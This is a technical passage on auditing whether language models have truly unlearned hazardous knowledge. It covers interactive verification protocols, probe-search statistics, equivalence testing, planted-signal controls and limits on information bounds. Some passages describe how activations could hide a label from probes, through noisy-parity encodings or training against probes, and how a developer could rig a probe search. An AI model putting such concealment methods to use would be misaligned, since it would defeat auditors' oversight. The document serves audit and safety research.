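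A testable learner may also reject. Real activations need not resemble a Gaussian distribution even after whitening, which fixes only their means and covariances. A rejection shows that the activations are not Gaussian, but not whether they contain the label.

### An auditor and a developer

A developer who claims that a model has forgotten something may have more labelled data and computing power than the auditor who checks the claim. Probably approximately correct (PAC) verification lets the auditor use those resources without trusting the developer. The two exchange messages, after which the auditor either accepts a classifier or rejects. No matter how the developer cheats, the auditor is unlikely to accept a classifier whose error rate is more than ε above that of the best classifier in a given family.

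*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara et al., 2024) gives a protocol that works for any finite family of classifiers. Suppose the auditor wants to rule out every classifier that uses three of a layer's 4,096 units, each recorded as on or off. Let ε be 0.1 and the permitted risk of failure be 5%.

1. The auditor collects activation vectors for a few thousand questions (a constant multiple of 4,500) and works out the correct labels for 296 of them. The auditor shuffles the vectors and sends them all to the developer without labels.
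2. The developer returns a label for every vector, together with a classifier that is supposedly close to the best in the family on those labels.
3. The auditor checks the 296 known labels and rejects if any is wrong.
4. The developer proves to the auditor that no classifier in the family has an error rate on the labelled vectors more than 2.5 percentage points below that of the submitted classifier.
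5. If the proof succeeds, the auditor accepts the classifier.

The developer cannot tell which labels the auditor will check. If more than 1.25% of the returned labels were wrong, the chance that all 296 checked labels were correct would be at most 0.9875²⁹⁶ = 2.4%. A smaller share of wrong labels would change the classifiers' error rates too little to matter.

Step 4 uses a general method for checking a long calculation without repeating it. The calculation evaluates every classifier in the family on every vector and compares the best score with the submitted classifier's score. The developer's work grows with the size of the family, but the auditor's grows only with a power of the logarithm of that size. This family has at most 11.4 billion × 2⁸ = 2.9 × 10¹² members, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about 41.

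Step 4 is designed to catch a developer who exaggerates the forgetting by submitting a poor classifier as the best one. After accepting a classifier, the auditor scores it on 1,000 new labelled examples. If it is wrong on half of them, its true error rate is at least 46.1%, so every three-unit classifier has an error rate of at least 36.1%. The auditor can conclude with 90% confidence that no three-unit classifier is more than 63.9% accurate.

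The auditor therefore supplies the questions, about 1,300 checked labels and a modest amount of computation, while the developer supplies the remaining labels, the search and the proof. The auditor must also take the activations directly from the model, since a developer who supplied them could send random numbers instead.

For larger families, no developer could do the computation required of an honest one. For example, there are 2^32,768, or about 10^9,864, linear classifiers with 4,096 weights of 8 bits each. Gur and colleagues consider the model trivial when the honest developer may take unlimited time. They also describe an earlier protocol that needs a similarly small number of checked labels. In that protocol, the developer only supplies labels, and the auditor does the search, which may take exponential time.

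The protocol also assumes that the activations determine the label, as they do when every question has one right answer and its own activation vector. If the label is partly random, an honest developer cannot reproduce the auditor's labels. Bun and colleagues cite a lower bound for this more general setting, in which the auditor needs at least a constant times √d/ε² labelled examples, where d is the VC dimension. For linear classifiers on 4,096 units with ε = 0.1, the bound is a constant times 6,400 examples.

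Bun and colleagues also show how to turn a verification protocol into a test for noise. The tester runs both sides of the protocol, giving the auditor's side the real data and running the developer's side as if the labels were coin flips. If the labels are coin flips, the auditor's side accepts a classifier with an error rate near 1/2. If some classifier in the family does clearly better than chance, the auditor's side must either reject or accept a classifier that also beats chance.

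Together with Kothari and Livni's theorem, this limits what verification can achieve. If both sides of such a protocol were efficient and the honest developer worked from random labelled examples, the test for noise would be an efficient refuter. An efficient learner would then exist that needed no help from a developer. Verification can reduce the auditor's share of the work, but someone still has to do the search when the family is hard to learn.

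### Hard cases and real activations

All these hardness results concern algorithms that must succeed on every data set, or on every label for a given distribution, and real activations may be much easier to learn from. Feldman and colleagues note that simple methods such as the perceptron, an early algorithm for training linear classifiers, seem robust to noise in practice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that efficient algorithms approach the best accuracy when each label is flipped independently with the same probability. If a model was never trained to hide a label, a competent probe's failure is therefore better evidence of absence than the worst case suggests.

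But hard cases can be simple. Daniely's assumption is about random formulas, and the noisy parity problem seems hard for a typical large subset of units. A network could easily write such a label into a layer by filling all but one of the chosen units with random bits, then setting the last so that the exclusive-or of all the chosen units equals the label in 90% of cases. Anyone who knows the subset can read the label immediately, but the best known general algorithms would take an impractical amount of time to find the subset.

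Training a model against probes, as with PARS, makes it riskier to assume that a layer is an easy case, because the training selects for activations that defeat those probes. Other efficient algorithms may still be able to read those activations. A freshly trained classifier could still read the output of Elazar and Goldberg's encoders, so it was much easier to read than encrypted data.

The hardness results rule out an efficient method that certifies absence whenever the information is absent, but someone could still find a proof for a particular layer. An auditor may also have the weights of later layers, in addition to activations and labels. If those layers still use the hidden information, their weights contain a working method for extracting it, and the auditor can start a probe from them instead of searching from scratch.

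## What a search over probes can show

Most researchers have neither an optimality certificate nor an efficient refuter for their probes, so they train many probes, varying the layer, the architecture, the random starting weights and hyperparameters such as the learning rate. If every probe fails, the strength of the evidence for absence depends on how likely the search was to find the information if it was there.

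### Sixty random trials

In a random search, each trial draws all the hyperparameters from a distribution the researcher fixed in advance. If each draw has probability p of giving a working probe, N independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^N.

| Share of settings that work | Chance that 60 trials all miss | Trials for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
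| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

Sixty random trials have a 95% chance of including one of the best 5% of settings. But if only 0.1% of settings work, almost all of the best 5% fail.

Sixty failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 4.9% of probe settings work. They don't put a limit on V-information, because a single working setting would be enough to extract the label.

The share of draws that work also depends on how the researcher draws the settings. Suppose a probe trains properly only with a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and the search covers 0.000001 to 0.1. If each factor of ten is equally likely, 20% of draws work. If the draws are uniform over the range, only 0.09% work, and 60 trials will probably all fail.

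*Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) extends this reasoning from success and failure to scores. If one trial scores at most y with probability F(y), the best of k trials scores at most y with probability F(y)^k. The paper uses the observed scores to put a confidence band around F, then converts it into a band for the median score of the best of k trials. The method needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it cannot bound how far a new score might exceed the highest one observed. So if the scores have no upper limit, the band's upper edge becomes infinite once k is large enough. By the same formula, 60 failures give 95% confidence only that 13 more trials would have a better than even chance of all failing.

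### Grids and smoothness

A grid search tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. We can't infer anything from it about the settings in between unless we assume that the score cannot change too quickly. *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) explains that without such an assumption, the loss at an untested point could be arbitrarily lower.

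The usual assumption is Lipschitz continuity. Rescale each of d hyperparameters to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that changing each of them by at most r changes a probe's expected accuracy by at most Lr. Divide the space into m^d equal cells and train a probe at the centre of each. Every setting then lies within 1/(2m) of a centre in every coordinate, so

$$\text{best accuracy anywhere}\;\le\;\text{best accuracy on the grid}+\frac{L}{2m}$$

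This treats the accuracies on the grid as exact. If L is 1, a margin of 5 percentage points requires m = 10, which means 10 runs for one hyperparameter and a million for six. A margin of 1 point with six hyperparameters requires 50⁶, or about 16 billion, runs. According to *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025), no method avoids this exponential growth in runs if Lipschitz continuity is all we know.

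*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out that a budget of 60 runs over six hyperparameters allows only about two values for each. With m = 2 and L = 1, the margin is 25 points, so even if every probe on the grid guessed at random, a probe with untested settings could still reach 75% accuracy. The researcher also has to justify L from outside the search, because the steepest change between grid points gives only a lower bound on L.

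A random search with the same budget tries 60 different values of every hyperparameter. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) notes that often only a few hyperparameters affect performance, which is why random search usually does better than a grid when there are many hyperparameters. Random search therefore helps a researcher find a working probe. But to use the survey's observation in an upper bound, the researcher would have to show that the other hyperparameters make no difference.

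Even the continuity assumption can fail for neural probes. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), Sohl-Dickstein trained a network with one hidden layer of 16 units over fine grids of two hyperparameters, usually the learning rates of its two layers. The boundary between settings where training converged and settings where it diverged stayed intricate under magnification across more than ten orders of magnitude. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports that the boundary's fractal dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, where a smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings are typically near this boundary, and that training only the output layer with squared error gives no fractal. A grid is therefore more reliable for linear probes, although a duality certificate makes it unnecessary for them.

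In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) later found a much smoother relationship between hyperparameters and score than Sohl-Dickstein had. They trained 1,024 models in each of three scenarios, including one with a small language model. Near the best setting, the expected score was close to a quadratic function of the hyperparameters, and the variation between seeds was close to normally distributed. The two results may be compatible, because Sohl-Dickstein kept the starting weights fixed, while averaging over seeds can smooth out fine detail.

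If the score is a quadratic function of the hyperparameters, the best scores from a random search follow a known distribution, and fitting it gives a confidence interval for the best possible expected score. Without noise, the probability that a trial's loss is within g of the lowest possible loss is proportional to g^(γ/2), where γ is the number of hyperparameters that matter. Halving g therefore takes twice as many trials if γ is 2 and eight times as many if γ is 6.

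This interval is as close as a search comes to an upper bound, but it is reliable only if the trials have reached the region around the best setting. If only 0.1% of settings work and they lie far from the rest, 60 trials will probably miss them. The results will then look like a smooth surface near chance, and the interval will lie near chance too. The interval also describes only what the training procedure can reach, and the best probe in V may do better.

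### Searches that mislead

The choice of search space can decide the conclusion. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) call this hyperparameter deception in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. They trained an image classifier with several algorithms. Adam did worse than simpler methods when they left one of its constants, ε, at its default value, but all the methods did about equally well when they also tuned ε. Their search for good values of ε ended at a range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹², which a search around the usual default of 10⁻⁸ would not have reached.

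"Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It" models a misleading search as the work of a demon that chooses the search distributions and seeds and may delete any results it dislikes. A procedure is t-non-deceptive if, whenever a demon with an expected computing time of t could lead us to believe a claim, it could not have led us to believe the opposite instead. The demon is a worst case, but it may be realistic in an audit of unlearning, since a developer who wants the probes to fail could choose a search in which they do.

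Their defence is to run K × R random trials, split them into R groups of K, and accept a conclusion only if every group supports it on its own. They prove that this is t-non-deceptive if

$$R\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

Here γ limits how much the permitted search distributions may differ, so that no setting is more than e^γ times as likely under one as under another. Suppose K is 10 and the demon can run at most 10,000 trials. With γ = 0.1, the defence needs 53 groups, or 530 trials. With γ = 1, it needs almost 47,000 trials, more than the demon can run, so the defence is practical only if everyone broadly agrees on where to search.

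Cooper and colleagues stress that the guarantee covers consistency, not true performance. If 0.1% of settings work, there is a 59% chance that all 530 trials miss them, and the 53 groups then lead to the same false conclusion. The rule is also too strict for successes, since one probe that works on fresh data is enough to show that the information is present.

One recommendation that helps with failed probes is to widen the search range until performance starts to get worse. This at least shows that the best settings do not lie just outside the range.

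### How many test items

A search can also miss a working probe because the test set is too small. A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size. Suppose a probe's true accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no label is 52%, and the researcher uses a one-sided test that wrongly reports success in 5% of cases when the accuracy is 50%. For 80% power, the number of test items must be about

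$$n\approx\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\times0.5}{0.02}\right)^2\approx3{,}900$$

A normally distributed variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time and by more than 0.842 standard deviations 20% of the time. A two-sided test needs about 4,900 items. With 1,000 items, the one-sided test has 35% power, so it would usually fail to detect the probe.

The linear probes in *The WMDP Benchmark* were tested on about 635 four-option biology questions. A probe whose true accuracy was 30% would have scored significantly above chance 88% of the time, but one whose true accuracy was 27% would have done so only about 32% of the time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds that underpowered experiments are common in language-processing research. It adds that when a small experiment finds a significant improvement, the estimate probably exaggerates the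 true effect or even gets its direction wrong.

*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) estimated power for probing experiments by repeatedly drawing test sets from a larger collection. In one experiment, Zhu, Wang and colleagues added random noise to word vectors and compared probes for verb tense on the noisy and original vectors. With noise of variance 0.1, 1,024 test items gave 80% power to detect the difference. With variance 0.03, they needed up to 16,384. In another experiment, 1,024 items were too few to distinguish probes on BERT from probes on the older GloVe vectors, but 4,096 were enough.

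Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for the number of training examples needed, but it contains a counting error. A linear probe on D activations has D + 1 weights, each stored in 32 bits, so there are 2^(32(D+1)) possible probes. They count 2³² × (D + 1), as if only one weight could vary at a time. For 4,096 dimensions, they calculate that 65,536 examples limit the error in accuracy to 3.9 percentage points. With the correct count, the limit is 167 points, which rules nothing out. Limiting the error to 5 points would take about 73 million examples instead of their 40,000. Their simulated power figures do not depend on this formula.

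They also suggest falling back on the hypothesis of no difference if a linear probe and a small neural network perform almost alike in a pilot study. This is a common mistake about null results, because failing to establish a difference does not establish that there is none. On one task, about 16,400 test items were not enough to distinguish the two kinds of probe reliably, and they concluded that the comparison had broken down. But the probes' accuracies still differed by 1.3 points on average.

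### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test starts from the hypothesis that the probe is guessing, so a small test set makes it easier to claim that the information is absent. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the probe beats chance by at least a stated margin. The researcher may claim a null result only if the data rule out that hypothesis, which is harder with a small test set.

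With yes-or-no labels, the test should also rule out accuracies well below 50%, because a probe that is right 45% of the time becomes right 55% of the time when its answers are reversed. The researcher therefore runs one test against each limit. The table shows four experiments in which the probe gets 50.5% of the test items right and the margin is 2 points. The upper limits are calculated at 95% confidence with the normal approximation.

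| Test items | Upper limit on accuracy | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 56.3% | Not significant | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 53.1% | Not significant | Inconclusive |
| 10,000 | 51.3% | Not significant | Within 2 points of chance |
| 100,000 | 50.8% | Significant | Within 2 points of chance |

The ordinary test gives the same result in the first three rows, but only the third row is good evidence that the probe's accuracy is close to chance. In the last row, the probe's accuracy is detectably above chance, but by less than the margin. If a probe's true accuracy is exactly 50%, the equivalence test needs about 5,400 items to have an 80% chance of showing that the accuracy is within 2 points of 50%.

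The researcher should fix the margin before seeing the results, based on how much a small advantage would help an attacker. Suppose an attacker could put the same question in 1,000 different forms, and a probe with 52% accuracy made independent errors on them. A majority vote would then be right 90% of the time, and a 2-point margin would be too generous, though errors on paraphrases are rarely independent.

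Reporting the best of many probes required a correction to the lower bound, but the claim that all 60 probes in a search lie within the margin needs no correction, provided each probe passes its own test at the 5% level. If one probe is outside the margin, the claim is wrongly accepted only if that probe's test is wrong, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Passing all 60 tests takes more data than passing one, though.

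All these tests concern probes that somebody has trained, not the rest of the family.

### Planting a signal

A researcher can find out what a search would miss by adding label information of known strength to the activations, running the whole search, and recording how often it finds that information. This is a positive control, like adding a known amount of a drug to a blood sample to check that a laboratory's test detects it.

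Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with variance 1. A researcher assigns balanced labels at random, so the original activations carry no information about them. The researcher then picks a random direction and moves each activation vector a distance a along it if the label is +1, or the same distance in the opposite direction if the label is −1. A linear probe that used this direction would be right with probability Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

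A trained probe has to estimate the direction. Take one whose weights are the difference between the two class means in 10,000 training examples. The noise in the 4,096 coordinates tilts the weights away from the planted direction and lowers the accuracy to about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2+4{,}096/10{,}000}}\right)$$

The search counts as a success if the probe gets more than 51.3% of 4,000 test items right, which would happen by luck 5% of the time.

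| Planted strength a | Accuracy of the ideal probe | Accuracy of the trained probe | Searches that find the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 52.0% | 50.2% | 7% |
| 0.10 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 19% |
| 0.15 | 56.0% | 51.4% | 53% |
| 0.20 | 57.9% | 52.4% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 53.6% | over 99% |

The search's detection limit is the weakest signal it finds at an acceptable rate. At a rate of 90%, the limit is about 0.20, a signal that an ideal linear probe would read with 58% accuracy. If the ideal probe's accuracy is only 52%, the search misses the signal 93% of the time. The earlier figure of 3,900 test items applies to a trained probe that is 52% accurate, and training such a probe takes a stronger signal than one an ideal probe reads with 52% accuracy.

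For real activations, the researcher has to measure these rates by repeating the search. If the search finds the planted signal in 29 runs out of 29, its sensitivity at that strength is at least 90%, with 95% confidence. With 60 trials per search, this requires training 1,740 probes for each strength. Each run should repeat every step of the real search, including the choice of layer and hyperparameters. A colleague should plant the signals, so that the person running the search cannot try harder on data sets they know contain one.

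A detection limit applies only to the form of signal that the researcher planted. If the label is the exclusive-or of two random bits and the researcher plants each bit along its own direction, linear probes will miss the label however strong the signal is. To draw conclusions about nonlinear information, the researcher also has to plant nonlinear signals and report a separate limit for each kind.

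### How much a failure should change our minds

Once the sensitivity is known, Bayes' theorem gives the weight of a failed search. Suppose the search finds the information in 90% of the models that have it, and gives a false alarm in 5% of the models that do not. If we thought beforehand that presence and absence were equally likely, the probability of presence after a failure is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.10}{0.5\times0.10+0.5\times0.95}=9.5\%$$

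A failed search can be good evidence that information is absent without proving it. The table shows how the result depends on the search's sensitivity and on the prior probability that the information is present. The false alarm rate is 5% throughout.

| Sensitivity | 10% beforehand | 50% beforehand | 90% beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 42% | 87% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 49% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

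The last column applies if earlier audits have found that a type of unlearning usually leaves the knowledge in place. In that case, finding nothing does not settle whether the knowledge is gone, even when the search has 90% sensitivity.

A second failed search with the same sensitivity would lower the 9.5% to about 1%, but only if the two searches fail for unrelated reasons. If both fail because the model encodes the label in a form neither can detect, the probability stays at 9.5%. Rerunning the same architecture with more seeds therefore adds less evidence than trying a different kind of extractor.

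The rate of false alarms matters much more when a search succeeds than when it fails. If the probability of presence is 50% before the search, a success raises it to 95% when the false alarm rate is 5%, but only to 64% when the rate is 50%. After a failed search, increasing the rate from 5% to 20% raises the probability of presence only from 9.5% to 11%. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, so a high rate of false alarms is a real possibility.

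### What unlearning leaves behind

The 90% figure is useful only if the search finds real leftovers as reliably as planted ones. Several experiments suggest that the two rates can differ greatly.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes RMU's random vector as "junk" that the model adds to its activations before layer 8 on hazardous text, which makes the model incoherent. A probe may then find no answer in the activations even if the weights still hold the facts. A planted signal differs because it puts the answer directly into the activations.

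*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* gives a different example. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many separate features. Suppressing one feature specific to French stopped Google's Gemma 3 from writing French, but the model still understood it. Shifting a label along one direction would be a poor imitation of this surviving ability.

The LessWrong post mentioned earlier, a 2026 replication of recovery experiments, tested six unlearned versions of Llama 3 (8B). It reports its null result for ILU-RMU's refusal direction unusually well. Removing the direction cut the refusal rate to zero, so the intervention took effect, and the 95% confidence interval excluded gains of more than 1.4 percentage points on the biology questions. Control directions had no effect either. A researcher who had set a margin of 2 points in advance could have concluded that removing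 refusal restored no meaningful amount of knowledge.

But removing another direction raised the same version's accuracy from 34.3% to 57.9%. This direction was the average difference between the activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous text. The original model scored 73.2%, so removing it recovered 61% of the lost accuracy. For RMU, the recovery was 57%. The recoveries of 64% and 19% given earlier for RMU and ILU-RMU belong to two other methods, negative preference optimization (NPO) and IDK-AP.

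Removing a direction gave no confirmed recovery in the versions unlearned with GradDiff and NPO-ILU, across 16 combinations of layer and averaging method. Even if those combinations had been chosen at random, 16 failures would show only that fewer than 17% of combinations work. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which contain no hazardous biology, then raised accuracy from 27.2% to 44.3% for NPO-ILU and from 26.4% to 54.1% for GradDiff.

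Neither gain is clear evidence of surviving knowledge. GradDiff's score on a test of general knowledge also rose by about 30 points, so the fine-tuning may have repaired a broken model. NPO-ILU still wrote incoherent text, and the replication attributes its gain to a change in which option the model tends to pick. But if the right answers are spread evenly, favoring particular letters would score only about 25%, so the model must have used something in the questions, perhaps through general test-taking skill.

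The replication also examined the models' explanations for questions whose answers changed after the direction was removed. Only 40% of RMU's explanations and 47% of ILU-RMU's supported the right answer. The samples were small, and even answers that were right all along had supporting explanations only 60% to 63% of the time. An auditor therefore has to decide whether a right letter with a contradictory explanation counts as knowledge before measuring how often a search finds knowledge.

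Models known to retain information after unlearning make better positive controls than planted vectors. The RMU model's accuracy on biology questions rose from 28.1% to 69.5% after the mathematics fine-tuning, while its general knowledge score fell slightly, so most of the biology knowledge had probably remained in the weights. A researcher could run the full probe search on the RMU model from before the fine-tuning. The model from Deeb and Roger's stress test, which still held the birthdays in its first half after unlearning, could also serve as a positive control.

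If the search finds planted signals 90% of the time but misses most of these known leftovers, its real sensitivity is below 90%. Suppose only 40% of what unlearning leaves behind resembles the planted signals, and the search always misses the rest. Its sensitivity is then 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, and a failed search lowers the probability that the information is present only from 50% to about 40%.

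## Upper bounds against every possible extractor

Every upper bound so far applies to a chosen family of probes, but an attacker can use any extractor. If V contains every function of the activations, V-information becomes Shannon mutual information, I(X; Y), and an upper bound on it would cover all attackers. However, no finite sample can give a useful bound on it without further assumptions about the activations or the label.

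### Coin flips and hidden functions

Suppose a researcher has a million examples with yes-or-no labels, and the activations have a continuous distribution, so no exact vector repeats. The labels could come from a separate coin flip for each example, in which case the activations would carry no information about them.

But the labels could also come from a hidden function of the activations. Someone could divide the space of activation vectors into 10¹⁴ equally likely cells, flip a coin for each cell, and list the results. Each example's label is the result for its cell. Anyone with the list can read every label from the activations, so the activations carry almost exactly 1 bit of information about the label.

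The data can reveal the hidden function only if two examples fall in the same cell. A million examples form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so the chance that any pair shares a cell is at most 0.5%. If none does, the labels are a million independent coin flips in both cases.

A procedure that gives a valid 95% upper bound for every distribution must report about 1 bit or more at least 95% of the time when there is a hidden function. It can't distinguish that case from noise, so it must do the same at least 94.5% of the time when the labels are noise. More examples don't help, because a hidden function can have more cells. For other labels, we can fill the list by drawing from the label's true distribution in each cell. The upper bound then can't fall much below the label's entropy, which is already a valid upper bound without any data.

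Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a similar result for the probability that a new example has label 1. If that probability is always 1/2, any assumption-free 95% confidence interval for it has an average length of at least 0.95, however large the sample is. A procedure that ignores the data could match this length by reporting the whole interval from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases and an empty interval in the rest.

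The same problem affects upper bounds on accuracy. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the labels are balanced, the best classifier has an accuracy of 1/2 plus half the total variation distance between the activations with label 1 and those with label 0. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) proves that no assumption-free upper bound on this distance can be useful for continuous distributions. The proof replaces one of the distributions with a very large sample from it. The sample has no points in common with the other distribution, so the distance becomes 1, but a researcher who draws only a few points from the sample can't distinguish it from the original distribution.

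### Repeats, unlabelled text and smoothness

Repeated activation vectors would help, because two examples with the same vector and different labels show that the vector doesn't determine the label. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) works out how many repeats are necessary. It defines the effective support size M as the number of distinct vectors that account for most of the probability. With n examples, the width of a confidence interval for the label's probability can shrink towards zero only if M is much smaller than n², and it is then at least of the order of M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

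With a million examples, M would have to be well below 10¹², but there are far more possible 20-word questions than that. A fixed benchmark of about 1,270 questions has few enough vectors, but repeats of a question would always have the same label, since each question has one right answer.

Lee and Barber also show that their lower limit on the width stays the same if the researcher knows the distribution of the activations exactly. Running the model on more unlabelled text helped Kong and Valiant's estimator for linear predictors, but it can't help here, because the uncertainty is about how the label depends on the activations.

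Recording each unit only as on or off makes the number of possible vectors finite but still far too large. Bun and colleagues point out that their distance between distributions becomes total variation distance when the family contains every yes-or-no function. For n on-off units, even testing whether all settings are equally likely takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, or about 10⁶¹⁶ for 4,096 units.

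Hidden functions are very jagged, so the researcher might assume that the label's probability changes smoothly with the activations. Lee and Barber note that if the degree of smoothness β is known, intervals can shrink in proportion to n^(−β/(2β+d)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. For β = 1 and d = 4,096, the exponent is −1/4,098, so halving the width takes 2^4,098, or about 10^1,234, times as many examples. If β is unknown, the researcher can't safely estimate it from the data.

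Some estimators of mutual information converge to the true value as the sample grows, but *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) explains that the number of samples needed depends on the true distribution, which the researcher doesn't know. Convergence therefore doesn't provide a confidence bound at any particular sample size.

### Bounding entropy from above and below

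Mutual information is a difference between two entropies:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

An upper bound on the information requires a lower bound on H(Y | X), which has to hold even for predictors nobody has thought of. A probe's expected log loss, also called its cross-entropy, is only an upper bound on H(Y | X).

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show that entropy is easier to bound from above than from below. A model's average test loss plus a Hoeffding margin gives an upper bound, even if the entropy is large. They prove a severe limit on lower bounds and compare such bounds to proofs that superintelligence cannot exist, because we can't rule out a model that predicts far better than any we have.

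Their main theorem concerns lower bounds on mutual information. Suppose a procedure computes a number from N samples, and for every possible distribution that number is below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, the number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. For N = 1,000, this limit is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits.

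The proof again depends on how rarely values repeat. A sample of N values from a distribution with many more than N² rare values will probably contain no rare value twice. It therefore looks the same as a sample from a distribution with only a constant times N² values, whose entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant, so no valid lower bound on entropy computed from such a sample can be higher than that. The same limit applies to mutual information between discrete variables, which can't exceed the entropy of either one. McAllester and Stratos extend this to continuous variables by sorting their values into bins. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends the result to f-mutual information, a wider class of measures.

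This theorem limits how high a lower bound can go. The hidden-function argument, not this theorem, shows that a failed probe can't give an upper bound. The theorem's limit also has no effect on ordinary probing labels. A yes-or-no label carries at most 0.693 nats, which is below the limit for every N. With 1,000 examples, the limit matters only when the label has more than about 148 million possible values, as it might if a probe reconstructs whole paragraphs that a model has memorized.

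The limit also applies only to procedures that must work for every distribution. Suppose a researcher trains a model on random 128-bit strings, so the label's entropy is known to be 128 bits. A probe puts half of its probability on one string and spreads the other half evenly over all of them, so its loss is about 1 bit when it is right and 129 bits when it is wrong. If it is right on all of 1,000 new examples, the Hoeffding margin is 128 × 0.0387 = 5 bits, and the activations carry at least 128 − 1 − 5 = 122 bits at 95% confidence. This bound is far above 27 bits because the researcher already knew the label's entropy and didn't have to estimate it from the sample.

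As a practical alternative, McAllester and Stratos estimate mutual information by estimating both entropies with cross-entropies and subtracting one from the other. In a synthetic test where the true mutual information was 106.3 nats, this gave 104.2, while the best lower-bound method gave 62.0. But each cross-entropy is an upper bound on an entropy, and the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. For randomly shuffled pairs of news articles, which should share no information, the estimate was −2.38 bits.

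### An extractor that already knows the answer

Even the exact mutual information may be the wrong thing to measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* makes this objection about syntax in BERT. It assumes that BERT never gives the same vector to two words in different contexts, which is plausible because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of vectors. The vectors and the sentence then have the same mutual information with any label, just as encrypted text and its plain text do. The paper concludes that searching for syntax in BERT by this measure makes no sense, because we know the answer in advance.

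The paper's experiments show how far real extractors are from the ideal one. It compares probes on multilingual BERT with probes on fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Under the paper's assumption, a BERT vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector, so a perfect probe on BERT could never do worse than a probe on fastText. For Turkish parts of speech, however, the BERT probe had a loss of 0.36 bits and the fastText probe 0.23. The BERT probe was the best of 50 from a random search, but it failed to extract at least 0.13 bits of available information.

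The paper recommends studying how easy information is to extract. It leaves the definition of ease to later work, though it mentions that Xu and colleagues' measure may already provide one. That measure depends on a restricted family of extractors, so an objection based on ease of extraction brings back the restriction that an upper bound against every extractor was supposed to remove.

The stag-party question raised the same problem for unlearning, because an unrestricted extractor could already contain the answer.

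A researcher can avoid this by inventing people, giving them random birthdays, and then training the model on them. The question "When was this person born?" no longer determines the answer, because another draw would have given another date. Averaged over the possible draws, an extractor fixed before the draw can get the birthday only from the model. The mutual information between the birthday and the activations then measures what the model retained. But this still doesn't give an upper bound, because the model could encode the birthday through a hidden function. To get an upper bound, the researcher has to change the activations themselves.

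### Replacing activations with a short code

One option is to replace the layer's activations with a code that has only a few possible values. Each value then appears many times in the data, and a lookup table with one entry per value can represent any extractor that reads the code.

Stefani, Huber and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information*, give an interval that holds for any two variables with finitely many values, at any sample size and for any distribution. They limit how far the observed frequencies can be from the true probabilities, and then how much such an error can change the mutual information. For a yes-or-no label and a code with K values, their formula for the number of examples starts from the equation

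$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\ln\big[(2K-1)(K-1)\big]+3\,h\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)=\gamma$$

where γ is the permitted error in nats and h is the binary entropy in nats. The smallest solution ε is the largest permitted sum of the errors in the frequencies. The number of examples is then

$$n=\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2^{2K}-2}{\alpha}$$

where α is the risk of failure. For K = 16, a permitted error of 0.1 bits (0.0693 nats) gives ε = 0.00513. With α = 0.05, the logarithm is 25.2, so n is about 1.9 million.

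We can do much better if we need only an upper bound. Let V contain the lookup tables whose probabilities all lie between 0.01 and 0.99. Counting the labels for each code value gives the table with the lowest training loss, m_n, so there is no doubt about whether training succeeded. Capping the probabilities raises the lowest possible loss by at most −log₂ 0.99 = 0.0145 bits. For a code C, the earlier one-sided bound becomes, at 95% confidence,

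$$I(C;Y)\;\le\;1-m_n+0.0145+6.63\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}\ \text{bits}$$

The right-hand column below shows how many examples are needed to bring this upper bound down to about 0.1 bits when the labels are noise. The bound includes the loss reduction from fitting noise, which totals about half a nat per table entry.

| Code values | Examples for an error of ±0.1 bits, Stefani and colleagues | Examples for an upper bound of 0.1 bits, one-sided |
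|---|---|---|
| 4 | 490,000 | 9,100 |
| 16 | 1.9 million | 9,300 |
| 256 | 41 million | 13,000 |
| 65,536 | 19 billion | 660,000 |

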